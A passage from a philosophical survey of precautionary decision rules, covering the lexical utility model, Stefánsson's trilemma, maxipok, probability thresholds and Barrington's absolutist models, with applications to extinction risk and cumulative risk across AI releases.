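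The proofs also do not cover complete ignorance, where nobody can compare any likelihoods. Stefánsson thinks that people are almost never in that position, and gives the example of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A decision-maker may have no numerical probabilities and no full list of side effects, yet have good evidence that geoengineering would make a global warming catastrophe somewhat less likely, which is enough for the proofs to apply. Stefánsson wrote in 2018 that nobody had formulated a plausible and precise decision rule, precautionary or not, for cases where people know that their list of outcomes is incomplete. The rule with a residual state, described earlier, is a more recent attempt.

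Finally, a defender can accept that a proof is valid but reject one of its premises. According to Stefánsson, Steel takes the results to show which principles of standard decision theory a supporter of precaution must give up. The boldest choice is to reject even the weak Archimedean condition, so that no benefit ever makes up for a greater chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson finds this too implausible for serious discussion, but leaves open whether someone could reject the condition without becoming an absolutist, as lexical theories try to do.

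## Giving catastrophe absolute priority

The most developed lexical theory is the lexical utility model, which Bartha and DesRoches proposed in 2021, partly in answer to the proofs that precaution is incoherent. Unlike an exclusion rule, the model ranks every option, starting with the one least likely to end in catastrophe, so it yields a choice even when every option is dangerous. But it also implies that no benefit can justify even the smallest increase in the chance of catastrophe.

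### The lexical utility model

Expected utility theory gives each outcome one number. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, explain that the lexical model gives it two. The first, $u_1$, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The second, $u_2$, is the outcome's ordinary utility. Each option X then has an expected utility on each scale:

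$$EU_1(X) = \sum_i p(s_i \mid X)\, u_1(X, s_i), \qquad EU_2(X) = \sum_i p(s_i \mid X)\, u_2(X, s_i)$$

Here the $s_i$ are the possible states of the world. The rule is to choose X over Y if

$$EU_1(X) > EU_1(Y), \quad \text{or} \quad EU_1(X) = EU_1(Y) \text{ and } EU_2(X) > EU_2(Y)$$

Since $u_1$ is always −1 or 0, $EU_1(X)$ is minus the probability of catastrophe. With the catastrophe line at −500, the three options from the earlier example have the following values.

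| Option | $EU_1$ | $EU_2$ | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| B | −0.01 | 89 | 3 |

The lexical model selects option C, as zero tolerance did. If C had a one-in-a-million chance of falling below the line, its $EU_1$ would drop to −0.000001 and the model would select A, even though A has half the expected utility. Zero tolerance would also select A in that case. The two rules differ only when every option carries some risk. If A's chance of catastrophe were two in a million and C's were still one in a million, zero tolerance would exclude all three options, while the lexical model would select C.

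The lexical model satisfies three of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and violates only continuity. Completeness and transitivity hold because any two pairs of numbers can be compared in this way and the resulting order contains no cycles. Independence holds because mixing two options with the same third option shrinks the gap between them on both scales by the same factor. The threshold version failed this test when B and C were each mixed with A. In the lexical model, the ticket containing B has an $EU_1$ of 0.25 × −0.01 = −0.0025 and the ticket containing C has an $EU_1$ of 0, so the second ticket ranks above the first, just as C ranks above B. Continuity fails because a lottery with any chance of catastrophe has a negative $EU_1$, so it can never be exactly as good as a safe option.

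The model also removes the need to justify the −1,000 in the example, because it doesn't need to compare catastrophe with ordinary losses. The second scale matters only between options with the same chance of catastrophe. Changing the utility of every catastrophe by a fixed amount changes both options' totals equally, so it can't affect the choice. If no outcome is catastrophic, every $EU_1$ is 0 and the rule is ordinary expected utility maximisation. Bartha and DesRoches can therefore present the model as a generalisation of the standard theory, in which precaution follows from how people value outcomes, without a separate precautionary principle.

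Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, extended the model to cases with several possible catastrophes. If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can happen, the rule minimises their expected number. But if a catastrophe is "terminal", meaning that nothing afterwards makes any difference, the rule minimises the probability that any occurs. Suppose one policy has a 5 percent chance of causing three catastrophes, and another has a 10 percent chance of causing one. The rule favours the second policy if the catastrophes are not terminal, because the expected number is 0.10 rather than 0.15. If they are terminal, it favours the first, because 5 percent is less than 10.

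Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne add further scales so that some catastrophes can take priority over others. One of their cases is former French president Nicolas Sarkozy's 2016 proposal to detain some people on a security watch list, which he justified by the precautionary principle. Someone who thinks that detaining unconvicted people is a catastrophe and never acceptable will put it on the top scale, while someone else may put terrorist attacks there and detention below. Both can use the same formal model and reach opposite conclusions, because the model takes each person's view of what is catastrophic as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also use lexical utilities, but to design AI agents that put an instruction to shut down above whatever task they are doing.

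### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The best-known objection to strong precautionary principles is that they forbid every option. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that such a principle is "literally paralyzing", because in the cases that matter every step, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates this with greenhouse gases. Failing to cut emissions will probably contribute to many deaths by the end of the century, but cutting them might cause economic changes that leave many people worse off. If any serious possible harm triggers the principle, it forbids both cutting emissions and failing to cut them.

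Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses from the status quo more than forgone gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry most about hazards that come easily to mind.

One response is that this objection attacks a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it assumes that any risk triggers the precautionary principle and that acting and not acting are about equally risky, but most formulations mention only severe dangers, and in past cases one risk was usually much larger than the other. This is a fair defence of precaution in general, and it helps an exclusion rule if the side effects of regulation are unlikely to be catastrophic. It does little to defend zero tolerance, because almost every policy on a powerful technology, including a ban, has some chance of contributing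 to human extinction. Some people argue, for instance, that not building advanced AI is also dangerous.

The lexical model answers the objection by requiring the option least likely to end in catastrophe when every option could. If a ban carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and permission a 3 percent chance, the model requires the ban. Peterson's rule lacked an instruction for cases where no option passes. A zero-tolerance rule with this instruction added makes exactly the same choices as the lexical model, so anyone who repairs zero tolerance in this way also takes on the model's problems.

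Steel rejects some simpler answers before proposing a different one. Per Sandin suggested applying precaution only to the danger that is salient in a given context. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery, for example, is guarding against infection and need not consider resistant bacteria. Steel replies that nothing justifies ignoring a plausible and significant harm of one's own action. Others argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a regulation is a government's own action, so any harm it causes would fall under the stricter duty not to cause harm.

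Steel's own answer relies on proportionality, which combines the consistency requirement described earlier with efficiency. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly precaution that the principle does not also forbid. One version of the principle restricts any activity with a scientifically plausible chance of causing a catastrophe. Steel thinks climate change meets this condition, since it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent of world output by 2050, which does not meet the condition. This version therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it. If a cheaper measure also met the consistency requirement, efficiency would favour it.

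Giving catastrophe absolute priority works only if one can tell which harms are catastrophic. Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's book, complained that the book never explains what makes something an economic catastrophe or how to compare one with a health catastrophe. It also matters whether lost opportunities count as harms. If they do, a precaution that delays a life-saving technology might fail the consistency test. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) describes a proposal to count lost opportunities as having a "potentially devastating implication".

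When acting and not acting both risk catastrophe, Steel's requirements may prevent a given version of the precautionary principle from recommending any precaution. Steel allows people to change the version, for example by requiring stronger evidence or a worse harm, but someone could keep adjusting it until it gave the answer they wanted. The lexical model can't be adjusted in this way. It would favour a ban that cost trillions of dollars even if the ban lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 2.000001 percent to 2 percent.

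### Stefánsson's trilemma

In 2024, Stefánsson argued in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that any such model must have one of three bad results. It makes a trivial difference in value extremely important, permits choices that go round in a circle, or sometimes permits no choice at all.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to lock down the economy early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and it counts 1,000 additional intensive care patients as a catastrophe. Its health experts agree that staying open would lead to at most 999, and the government is about to decide that the economic gain is worth it. Then a fringe expert predicts 1,000. Everyone considers this expert the least reliable, but the prediction has some chance of being right. Under the lexical model, no economic gain could now justify staying open.

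Holding that some benefit could justify risking 999 patients but none could justify risking 1,000 makes sense only if the difference between the two numbers is enormously important, and for society as a whole it is trivial. A defender might say that hospitals have 999 intensive care beds, so one more patient would force doctors to decide who goes without. Stefánsson replies that this is tragic for one patient but hardly explains why the two risks should be treated so differently. The defender could instead count every death as a catastrophe, as Steel and Bartha suggest one might in a case about allocating treatment. But then no economic gain could justify any increase in the expected number of deaths, which would rule out most of what governments do.

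Making the line vague, the obvious way to avoid this problem, can make the ranking of policies circular, although the model was supposed to guarantee transitivity. Suppose 900 patients is clearly not a catastrophe, 1,100 clearly is, and no single extra patient turns a non-catastrophe into a catastrophe. Policy 0 leads to at most 900 patients. Each later policy, up to policy 200, raises that maximum by one and brings a larger economic gain. If the gains are big enough, each policy is better than the one before. But policy 200 risks a clear catastrophe and policy 0 does not, so policy 0 is better than policy 200 whatever the gains.

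Someone could reply that for some steps in the middle of the sequence, there is no fact about which policy is better. Stefánsson answers that if the government may then choose either policy, it can still go up the whole sequence and back to the start. It could avoid this by remembering its earlier choices and refusing to complete the circle, but Stefánsson thinks that a ranking of public policies should depend on the policies, not on the chooser's history. If the government may choose neither policy, and there are only two, it is paralysed, which is the problem the lexical model was meant to solve.

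Exclusion rules face the same trilemma because they also depend on a catastrophe line. In the threshold version, the fringe expert's prediction has no effect if its chance of being right is below the limit. But the problem remains when better evidence puts that chance above the limit. If the worst case has a 10 percent chance and the limit is 1 percent, the rule again allows any sufficiently profitable policy with a worst case of 999 patients and excludes every policy with a worst case of 1,000, as long as a safer option is available.

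The first of the three results seems the easiest to accept, because governments often draw sharp lines, such as speed limits and voting ages, without believing that anything special happens at them. But a government that draws a line for convenience has good reason to make an exception when going slightly past it would bring a very large benefit, so convenience can justify having a line without justifying giving it absolute priority.

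### Extinction as an all-or-nothing outcome

The intensive care example works because patients come one at a time. Human extinction, however, may differ in kind from near-extinction. Stefánsson grants this for the sake of argument, along with similar claims about climatic tipping points and ecosystem collapse. If extinction does differ in kind, it is a natural place to draw the line for catastrophe.

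A referee of Stefánsson's paper doubted even this. Extinction may matter because it limits how many people ever live, and that is a matter of degree. Humanity will also presumably die out eventually, so a policy against extinction must mean a policy against extinction before some date, and no date is much more important than the day after it. The broader idea of existential catastrophe is more clearly a matter of degree, because it includes any "drastic" loss of humanity's prospects, and losses can be more or less drastic.

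Even if extinction is all-or-nothing, its probability comes in degrees. Stefánsson's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN first ran in 2008. A few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Courts dismissed their lawsuits, and CERN's own review found no danger. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, even though nobody could be completely certain the critics were wrong. If leaving the machine off carried no comparable risk, the lexical model would have required CERN to abandon it, however valuable the physics and however tiny the chance of disaster. If people could ignore risks below some limit, the jump to absolute priority would still occur, but at that limit instead of at zero.

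This argument assumes that extinction is finitely bad, so a tiny increase in its probability is a minor loss. A defender who thought extinction infinitely bad could deny that any increase is minor. In reply, Stefánsson quotes the philosopher John Broome, who argues that there must be a limit to how bad anything that happens here can be, because humans are a finite species on a finite planet. Stefánsson suspects that Bartha, DesRoches and Steel would accept the result about the collider, and admits that it may follow from precaution itself rather than from a defect in their model.

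### The model as an approximation

Bartha and DesRoches's main practical argument, as Stefánsson reports it, is that a lexical model, which gives catastrophe absolute priority, is useful even if it is not strictly correct. In some high-stakes decisions, probabilities and utilities are too uncertain for anyone to calculate expected utility. In others, people may choose as if their preferences were discontinuous over the range of probabilities and benefits that could realistically arise. Steel and Bartha add that a roughly correct lexical model may produce better results than a continuous one that requires precise probabilities.

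Giving catastrophe absolute priority can lead to the same choice as maximising expected utility, with much less work. Suppose that a project would be worth at most 100 if it went well, that a catastrophe is worth −1,000,000, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Experts put the chance of catastrophe somewhere between 1 and 10 percent. The expected loss from catastrophe is then at least 10,000, far more than the project could gain, so both rules lead to rejecting the project, whichever expert is right.

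But the approximation is only good within that range. Once the chance of catastrophe falls below about 1 in 10,000, the project has positive expected utility, but the lexical model still rejects it. The model also goes wrong if doing nothing carries nearly the same risk, because the tiny difference in risk then determines the choice, however large the benefits. The practical defence therefore supports giving priority to avoiding catastrophe when the difference in risk is large compared with the possible benefits, but not absolute priority in the cases Stefánsson uses against the model. Stefánsson accepts much of this, and says that someone who uses the lexical model may do better, even in extremely important decisions, than someone who attempts a full calculation.

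### Maxipok and its critics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar rule, "maxipok", from a different starting point. Under maxipok, people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Stefánsson notes that the lexical model implies maxipok if the catastrophe is human extinction. Maxipok corresponds to the first step of the lexical rule, but it doesn't specify how to choose between options with the same probability of an OK outcome.

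Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, not as a claim that survival has absolute priority. The future could contain so much value that anyone who simply adds up expected welfare would put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. On this reasoning, maxipok is a shortcut to maximising expected utility, so it fails if other actions could do as much good.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that maxipok can favour an option with lower expected value. They imagine a future in which small terrorist groups could use bioweapons to kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to 0, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. If survival without the government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the status quo has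 an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99 and the world government has an expected value of 95. Maxipok still favours the world government because it eliminates the risk of extinction.

They separate the two effects with a formula. Let $P_x$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one takes action *x*, and $K_x$ the expected value of the future if catastrophe is avoided. With *b* as the baseline action, the gain from *x* is

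$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

The first term is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. For the world government, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is −4, but maxipok uses only the first term.

Ignoring the second term would be reasonable if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing people did could produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and reject the main arguments for it. One argument, suggested by Bostrom, is that sufficiently good civilisations might all converge on the best path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a permanent dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it. Another argument is that value has an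 upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would come close to. But an upper limit does not imply a lower one, so futures could still vary enormously.

The third argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than any other likely use, which would make nearly all futures close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but point out that different groups might divide the resources of space. If only one group used its share in the best way, the value of the future could fall anywhere between the extremes. They also think that decisions this century could have permanent effects without any catastrophe, for instance if advanced AI allowed one set of values or institutions to become entrenched.

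The case against Dichotomy is persuasive, though the percentages in the world government example are invented. If the government reduced the risk from 10 percent to 0, it would be the better choice, with an expected value of 95 against 90. A defender of the lexical model could also say that the argument is irrelevant because the model isn't meant to maximise expected value. But that reply makes the model's verdict harder to accept, because absolute priority would favour the world government even if it reduced the risk of extinction by one in a billion and made the future half as good.

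The defender could also call the loss of freedom a catastrophe, but a 5 percent loss is not drastic, and drawing a line anywhere between 5 percent and a drastic loss brings back the trilemma. Zero tolerance also selects the world government, because the status quo carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. A threshold rule with a limit of 2 percent allows both options and selects the status quo, while a limit of half a percent rules out the status quo and selects the world government, as maxipok does.

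## Tolerating small risks

Under both zero tolerance and the lexical model, a minute chance of catastrophe can settle a choice. The threshold version avoids this by permitting risks within its limit. Moral philosophers have examined the same idea in a debate about absolute prohibitions. Absolutists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however good their consequences. But people often don't know whether an act is of the forbidden kind, so absolutists need a rule for acts that might be.

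Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules for when a risk of wrongdoing makes an action forbidden. The first forbids any action that has some chance of being wrong. This rules out almost everything, since any action might break a promise the person has forgotten. The second forbids only actions that are certain to be wrong, which has almost no effect because almost nothing is certain. The third forbids actions whose probability of being wrong exceeds a limit between 0 and 1. Huemer argues that this rule fails too, because risks that are each below the limit can together exceed it.

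### Acts that pass alone and fail together

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raised this problem with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose a moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who poses the threat unknowingly, and nobody knows which the skier is. Now suppose two such skiers threaten different groups, and each has an independent 9 percent chance of being innocent. If the theory tolerates up to a 10 percent chance of killing an innocent skier, it permits shooting each one, considered alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is $1 - 0.91^2$, or about 17 percent, so the theory forbids shooting both.

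The two farm chemicals in Stefánsson's argument about Sub-alternative Dominance have the same structure. Huemer calls the moral principle at stake "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases like a bomb with two wires, where cutting either one alone defuses it but cutting both sets it off.

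A defender of the limit could say that each shot is a separate choice and that the combined risk doesn't matter. But Jackson and Smith also imagine a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. Firing it looks like a single act with a 17 percent chance of killing an innocent person, so the theory would permit the killings only if the marksman used two bullets.

The defender could instead say that the first shot makes the second one wrong. Huemer replies that this would prohibit almost any system of criminal justice. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing the innocent is 1 percent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.001 percent. After a million such convictions, the courts would expect to have punished ten innocent people, and would almost certainly have punished at least one. It is also unclear whose risks to add together. If each jury counts only its own,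 then under a 5 percent limit a new jury would need to be 95 percent sure of guilt, while one that had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence would need to be 99 percent sure.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), answer that moral constraints protect individual people, so risks to different people should not be added together. Huemer objects that this makes it too easy to endanger crowds. Suppose a soldier can end a war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities, which a computer picks at random. With a limit of 10 percent per person, the rule forbids the shooting but allows the soldier to kill a million people, because each resident of the ten cities has only a 10 percent chance of being killed.

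The individualist answer doesn't help with human extinction, even if it works for skiers and juries. Every extinction risk falls on the same people, so the risks add up for each person as well. Huemer's solution is to give up absolute weight. If the reason against a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight *W*, then the reason against a violation with probability *p* has weight *pW*. *W* can be very large, but a large enough benefit can always outweigh it, which defenders of exclusion rules want to deny.

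### Limiting expected violations

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proposes a rule called Filtered Maximization, which works like the threshold version but limits the expected amount of wrongdoing instead of its probability. Each outcome *o* has a "duty value" *d*(*o*), which measures how far the agent upholds or violates their duties in it. The agent first removes every act for which

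$$\sum_i p_i \, d(o_i) < -k$$

where *k* sets the limit, and then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. In Barrington's example, killing one person has a duty value of −10 million and *k* is 1,000. The rule therefore removes any act with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person, or more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing two.

Barrington tests the rule on a man choosing a car to drive to work. One car is wired to launch all the world's nuclear weapons if it crashes. The risk given below for the unsafe car is assumed.

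| Car | Chance of a fatal crash | Deaths in a crash | Expected duty value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | −10,000 | Removed |
| Well maintained | 1 in 1 million | 1 | −10 | Kept |
| Wired to the weapons | 1 in 1 million | 8 billion | −80 billion | Removed |
| Self-driving | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | −0.001 | Kept |

A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the *probability* of killing anyone would not rule out the car wired to the weapons. Maximising expected utility at the next step would normally rule it out, but a large enough benefit could change that result, whereas Filtered Maximization rules the car out regardless of the benefit.

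Barrington leaves open what to do when the filter removes every act. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) gives a simpler model that covers that case. The agent calculates each act's expected duty violation, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number, and chooses the act with the smallest rounded violation. Ordinary expected value, without rounding, breaks ties. Suppose one killing counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.05. A 1 percent chance of killing one person rounds to zero, so ordinary benefits can justify it. A 1 percent chance of killing a hundred people comes to −1, which ordinary benefits can't justify. If the only two options carry a 50 and a 51 percent chance of killing one person, both round to −0.50, and the agent chooses the one with the higher ordinary expected value. Under the lexical model, the agent would have to choose the 50 percent option whatever the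 benefits.

A small difference is still decisive when it crosses a rounding boundary, such as the one between 52 and 53 percent. Barrington accepts this because an agent who would always take slightly more risk for a large enough benefit would just be maximising expected value.

Barrington designed the rounding model for AI systems themselves. An AI that wants to kill millions of people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have a good reason to do so, so an absolute prohibition guards against mistakes in its goals. A developer could train one module to propose acts and another to veto any whose expected violation is too large. Alternatively, training could penalise a system for taking the risk, whatever the result. For example, a system that prescribed a headache pill with a 50 percent chance of killing the patient would receive a penalty even if the patient recovered.

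### Ronnie's Revolver

Both of Barrington's models violate Savage's sure-thing principle. On this principle, if a person ought to do A given that some event happens, and also given that it doesn't, then they ought to do A. Barrington's example is Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded.

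| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Ronnie kills Amber | Amber gets a fright |
| Don't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

If a 1 percent risk of killing one person is permissible, Ronnie ought to pull the trigger when enough lives are at stake. But if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, he would have a duty not to pull it, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. So he ought to pull the trigger if he doesn't know whether chamber 1 is loaded, but ought not to if he does know, whether it is loaded or not.

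Barrington argues that Ronnie's uncertainty changes what his duty requires, because the risk is too small for the prohibition to apply while the possible benefit remains. Barrington also compares a case in which the many deaths would occur if chamber 67 were loaded, rather than if chamber 1 were. Pulling the trigger then seems acceptable, and it is hard to see why it should matter which of two equally likely chambers threatens the other people. The defence is reasonable, but Barrington acknowledges that it lets Ronnie pull the trigger even though he knows that God, if asked, would tell him not to, whatever the facts were.

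An exclusion rule that counts every catastrophe, whoever causes it, can't go wrong in this way. If chamber 1 is loaded, the many deaths are worse than Amber's, so the rule would not favour holding fire. It still violates the sure-thing principle, but only in the milder way shown by the two tickets in the opening example, where mixing in a safe option brought a forbidden risk under the limit. But an AI developer that counted only the catastrophes its own systems caused, and not those a rival might cause, could end up in Ronnie's position.

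Barrington finds a related problem harder to excuse. Suppose 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded, so pulling the trigger is clearly forbidden. If Ronnie tosses seven coins and pulls only if all of them land heads, the chance of killing Amber falls to $0.99 \times 0.5^7$, or about 0.8 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, the rule permits this plan, although tossing the coins gives him no better reason to shoot.

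### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to tolerate small risks is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended recent versions. The idea is attractive because expected utility theory can otherwise recommend staking almost everything on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. In one of Monton's cases, which Barrington describes, a person with 1,000 days to live can stake 999 of them on a series of up to 999 coin tosses. If the first head comes on toss *n*, the person wins $2^n$ days. The expected prize is 999 days, but the person has a 7 in 8 chance of being left with fewer than ten days to live.

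Under the threshold version, a permitted chance of catastrophe still counts towards expected utility. Suppose the limit is 1 percent, and option B has a 0.5 percent chance of yielding −1,000 and otherwise yields 100. B's expected utility is 94.5. A safeguard that removed the risk, at a loss of 1 unit of utility, would raise this to 99, so the threshold version recommends the safeguard. Someone who treated 0.5 percent as zero would value B at 100 and reject it.

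Ignoring small probabilities also makes decisions depend on irrelevant details. Barrington describes two commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles and must not kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray, and the commanders ignore any possibility that is less than 0.3 percent likely. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it, so he can't run the test. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 and 101 people in them, and each building has a 0.2 percent chance of being hit. Doris ignores both possibilities and goes ahead. An exclusion rule treats the commanders alike, because it uses the total chance of catastrophe.

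Some objections to ignoring small probabilities also apply to thresholds. Petra Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), argues that anyone who ignores small probabilities violates independence and continuity and is therefore open to money pumps. An exclusion rule with a threshold violates the same axioms. Barrington replies that such arguments show only that the agent ends up with a worse outcome, and an absolutist doesn't judge acts by outcomes alone. This reply is less convincing for an exclusion rule whose whole purpose is to avoid bad outcomes.

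Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that the problem is much more general. In their example, each trade in a series multiplies the size of a prize by ten and the chance of winning it by 0.999. Each trade looks like a clear improvement, but after 10,000 of them the chance of winning is about 1 in 22,000, and it keeps falling towards zero with further trades. They prove that every theory must be "reckless", be "timid" or violate transitivity. On a reckless theory, it is better to give up a sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a huge one. On a timid theory, there is a point at which a tiny extra risk is not worth taking, however large the gain. A threshold rule is timid, because under it no benefit can justify raising a risk from just under the limit to just over it. Expected utility theory is reckless if utility has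 no upper limit. The result therefore counts against thresholds only for someone who finds recklessness easier to accept than timidity.

### Lower limits for larger catastrophes

A single probability limit would apply equally to a disaster that kills a thousand people and one that kills everyone. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price accuses *Nature* of forgetting this in a 2023 editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Anyone who dismisses such a risk needs to be extremely confident, because a mistake could be catastrophic.

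Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

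Filtered Maximization makes the limit inversely proportional to the number of deaths. If the highest permissible chance of killing one person is 1 in 10,000, the limit for killing 8 billion people is 1 in 80 trillion, which is close to zero tolerance in practice. Starting from Price's figure instead makes the filter too lenient. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, so a filter that allowed it would also allow an act that was certain to kill 800 people.

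The limit could fall more slowly than deaths rise, or extinction could have its own limit, much as Barrington allows some duties to rank above others. Either seems better than strict proportionality, but both require defending another number. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, shows how hard it is to choose one. A $10^{-30}$ chance of extinction is not worth worrying about, since crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product. Yet Häggström does not conclude from this alone that the risk is forbidden, because disputes about tiny probabilities remain unresolved.

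### Accumulation across AI releases

A low limit on each decision can still permit a high total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. His own is 2 percent for AI development as a whole, partly because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström, writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, warns against applying this limit to single releases. If a 2 percent risk were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for each of its successors and rivals too, and after a few dozen releases at that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

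If each release independently carries a probability *p* of catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is $1 - (1-p)^n$.

| Risk per release | 10 releases | 35 releases | 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00035% | 0.001% |

If each release carries a 2 percent risk, the total risk first exceeds one half at the 35th release. This assumes that the releases are fully independent, which is unlikely. If the 2 percent mostly reflects doubt about whether a shared safety method works at all, a run of harmless releases is evidence that it does, and the total grows more slowly. But later systems will probably be more capable, and a method that works for weak systems may fail for strong ones. The table therefore illustrates how a limit on the risk of each release can still allow a large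 total risk, but it is not a forecast.

The obvious remedy is to limit the total risk by giving each decision-maker a lifetime budget. For example, each of 35 equally risky releases could carry a risk of at most about 0.058 percent if the total had to stay within 2 percent. Barrington suggests a similar adjustment for AI agents, which could round fewer small risks down to zero after they had already taken some. Without it, an agent could split one certain killing into many acts that each had a small chance of causing it, and every act would be permissible.

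Budgets raise Huemer's question of whose risks to count. If five companies each have a budget of 2 percent and use all of it, the combined risk is about 9.6 percent. If they share one budget, each has a reason to release early, before the others use it up. A single regulator could avoid this by controlling the budget for everyone, but it would have to count risks that humanity had already survived. If the regulator has a budget of 2 percent and has used 1.9 percent without a disaster, it must reject a release with a 0.2 percent risk, although a new regulator facing the same future could approve it.

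To get the most benefit from its risk budget, the regulator should accept the releases that offer the most benefit per unit of risk, down to some cut-off. Within the budget, this is very close to Huemer's solution, which is to maximise expected utility with a large but finite disutility for catastrophe. The budget still adds a firm limit on total risk, which may be useful if the regulator doesn't trust its own estimates of the benefits.

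### When a limit makes information harmful

Free information never lowers expected utility for someone who maximises it, because they can always ignore the information. Under a limit on risk, free information can make the expected outcome worse. In the opening example, option B has exactly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, so a limit of 1 percent permits it. The rule then selects B over the safe option C, because B has an expected utility of 89 and C has 20.

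Now suppose a free test can give a better estimate of B's risk. With probability 1/3 it puts the risk at 2 percent, and with probability 2/3 at 0.5 percent, which average out to the original 1 percent. After the bad result the rule excludes B, and the agent gets C, worth 20. After the good result the agent chooses B, which is now worth 94.5. The expected utility of taking the test is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 20 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 94.5 \approx 69.7$$

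Taking the test lowers expected utility by about 19 for an agent who follows the rule, so the agent would give up some utility to avoid it. An expected utility maximiser would choose B after either result, so it would lose nothing by taking the test.

The test reduces the overall chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.33 percent, which many people would consider worth the loss. But the threshold version counts this reduction only through its effect on expected utility, because a 1 percent risk was already acceptable. Zero tolerance doesn't have the problem, because an option with no chance of catastrophe still has none after any test, so new information can only add to the permitted options.

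Operations researchers discovered this effect decades ago. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced a method for planning under uncertainty. In its basic form, the planner pursues an objective while limiting the probability of missing some target. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) then gave an example in which information from a sample had a negative value and perfect information had an even lower value.

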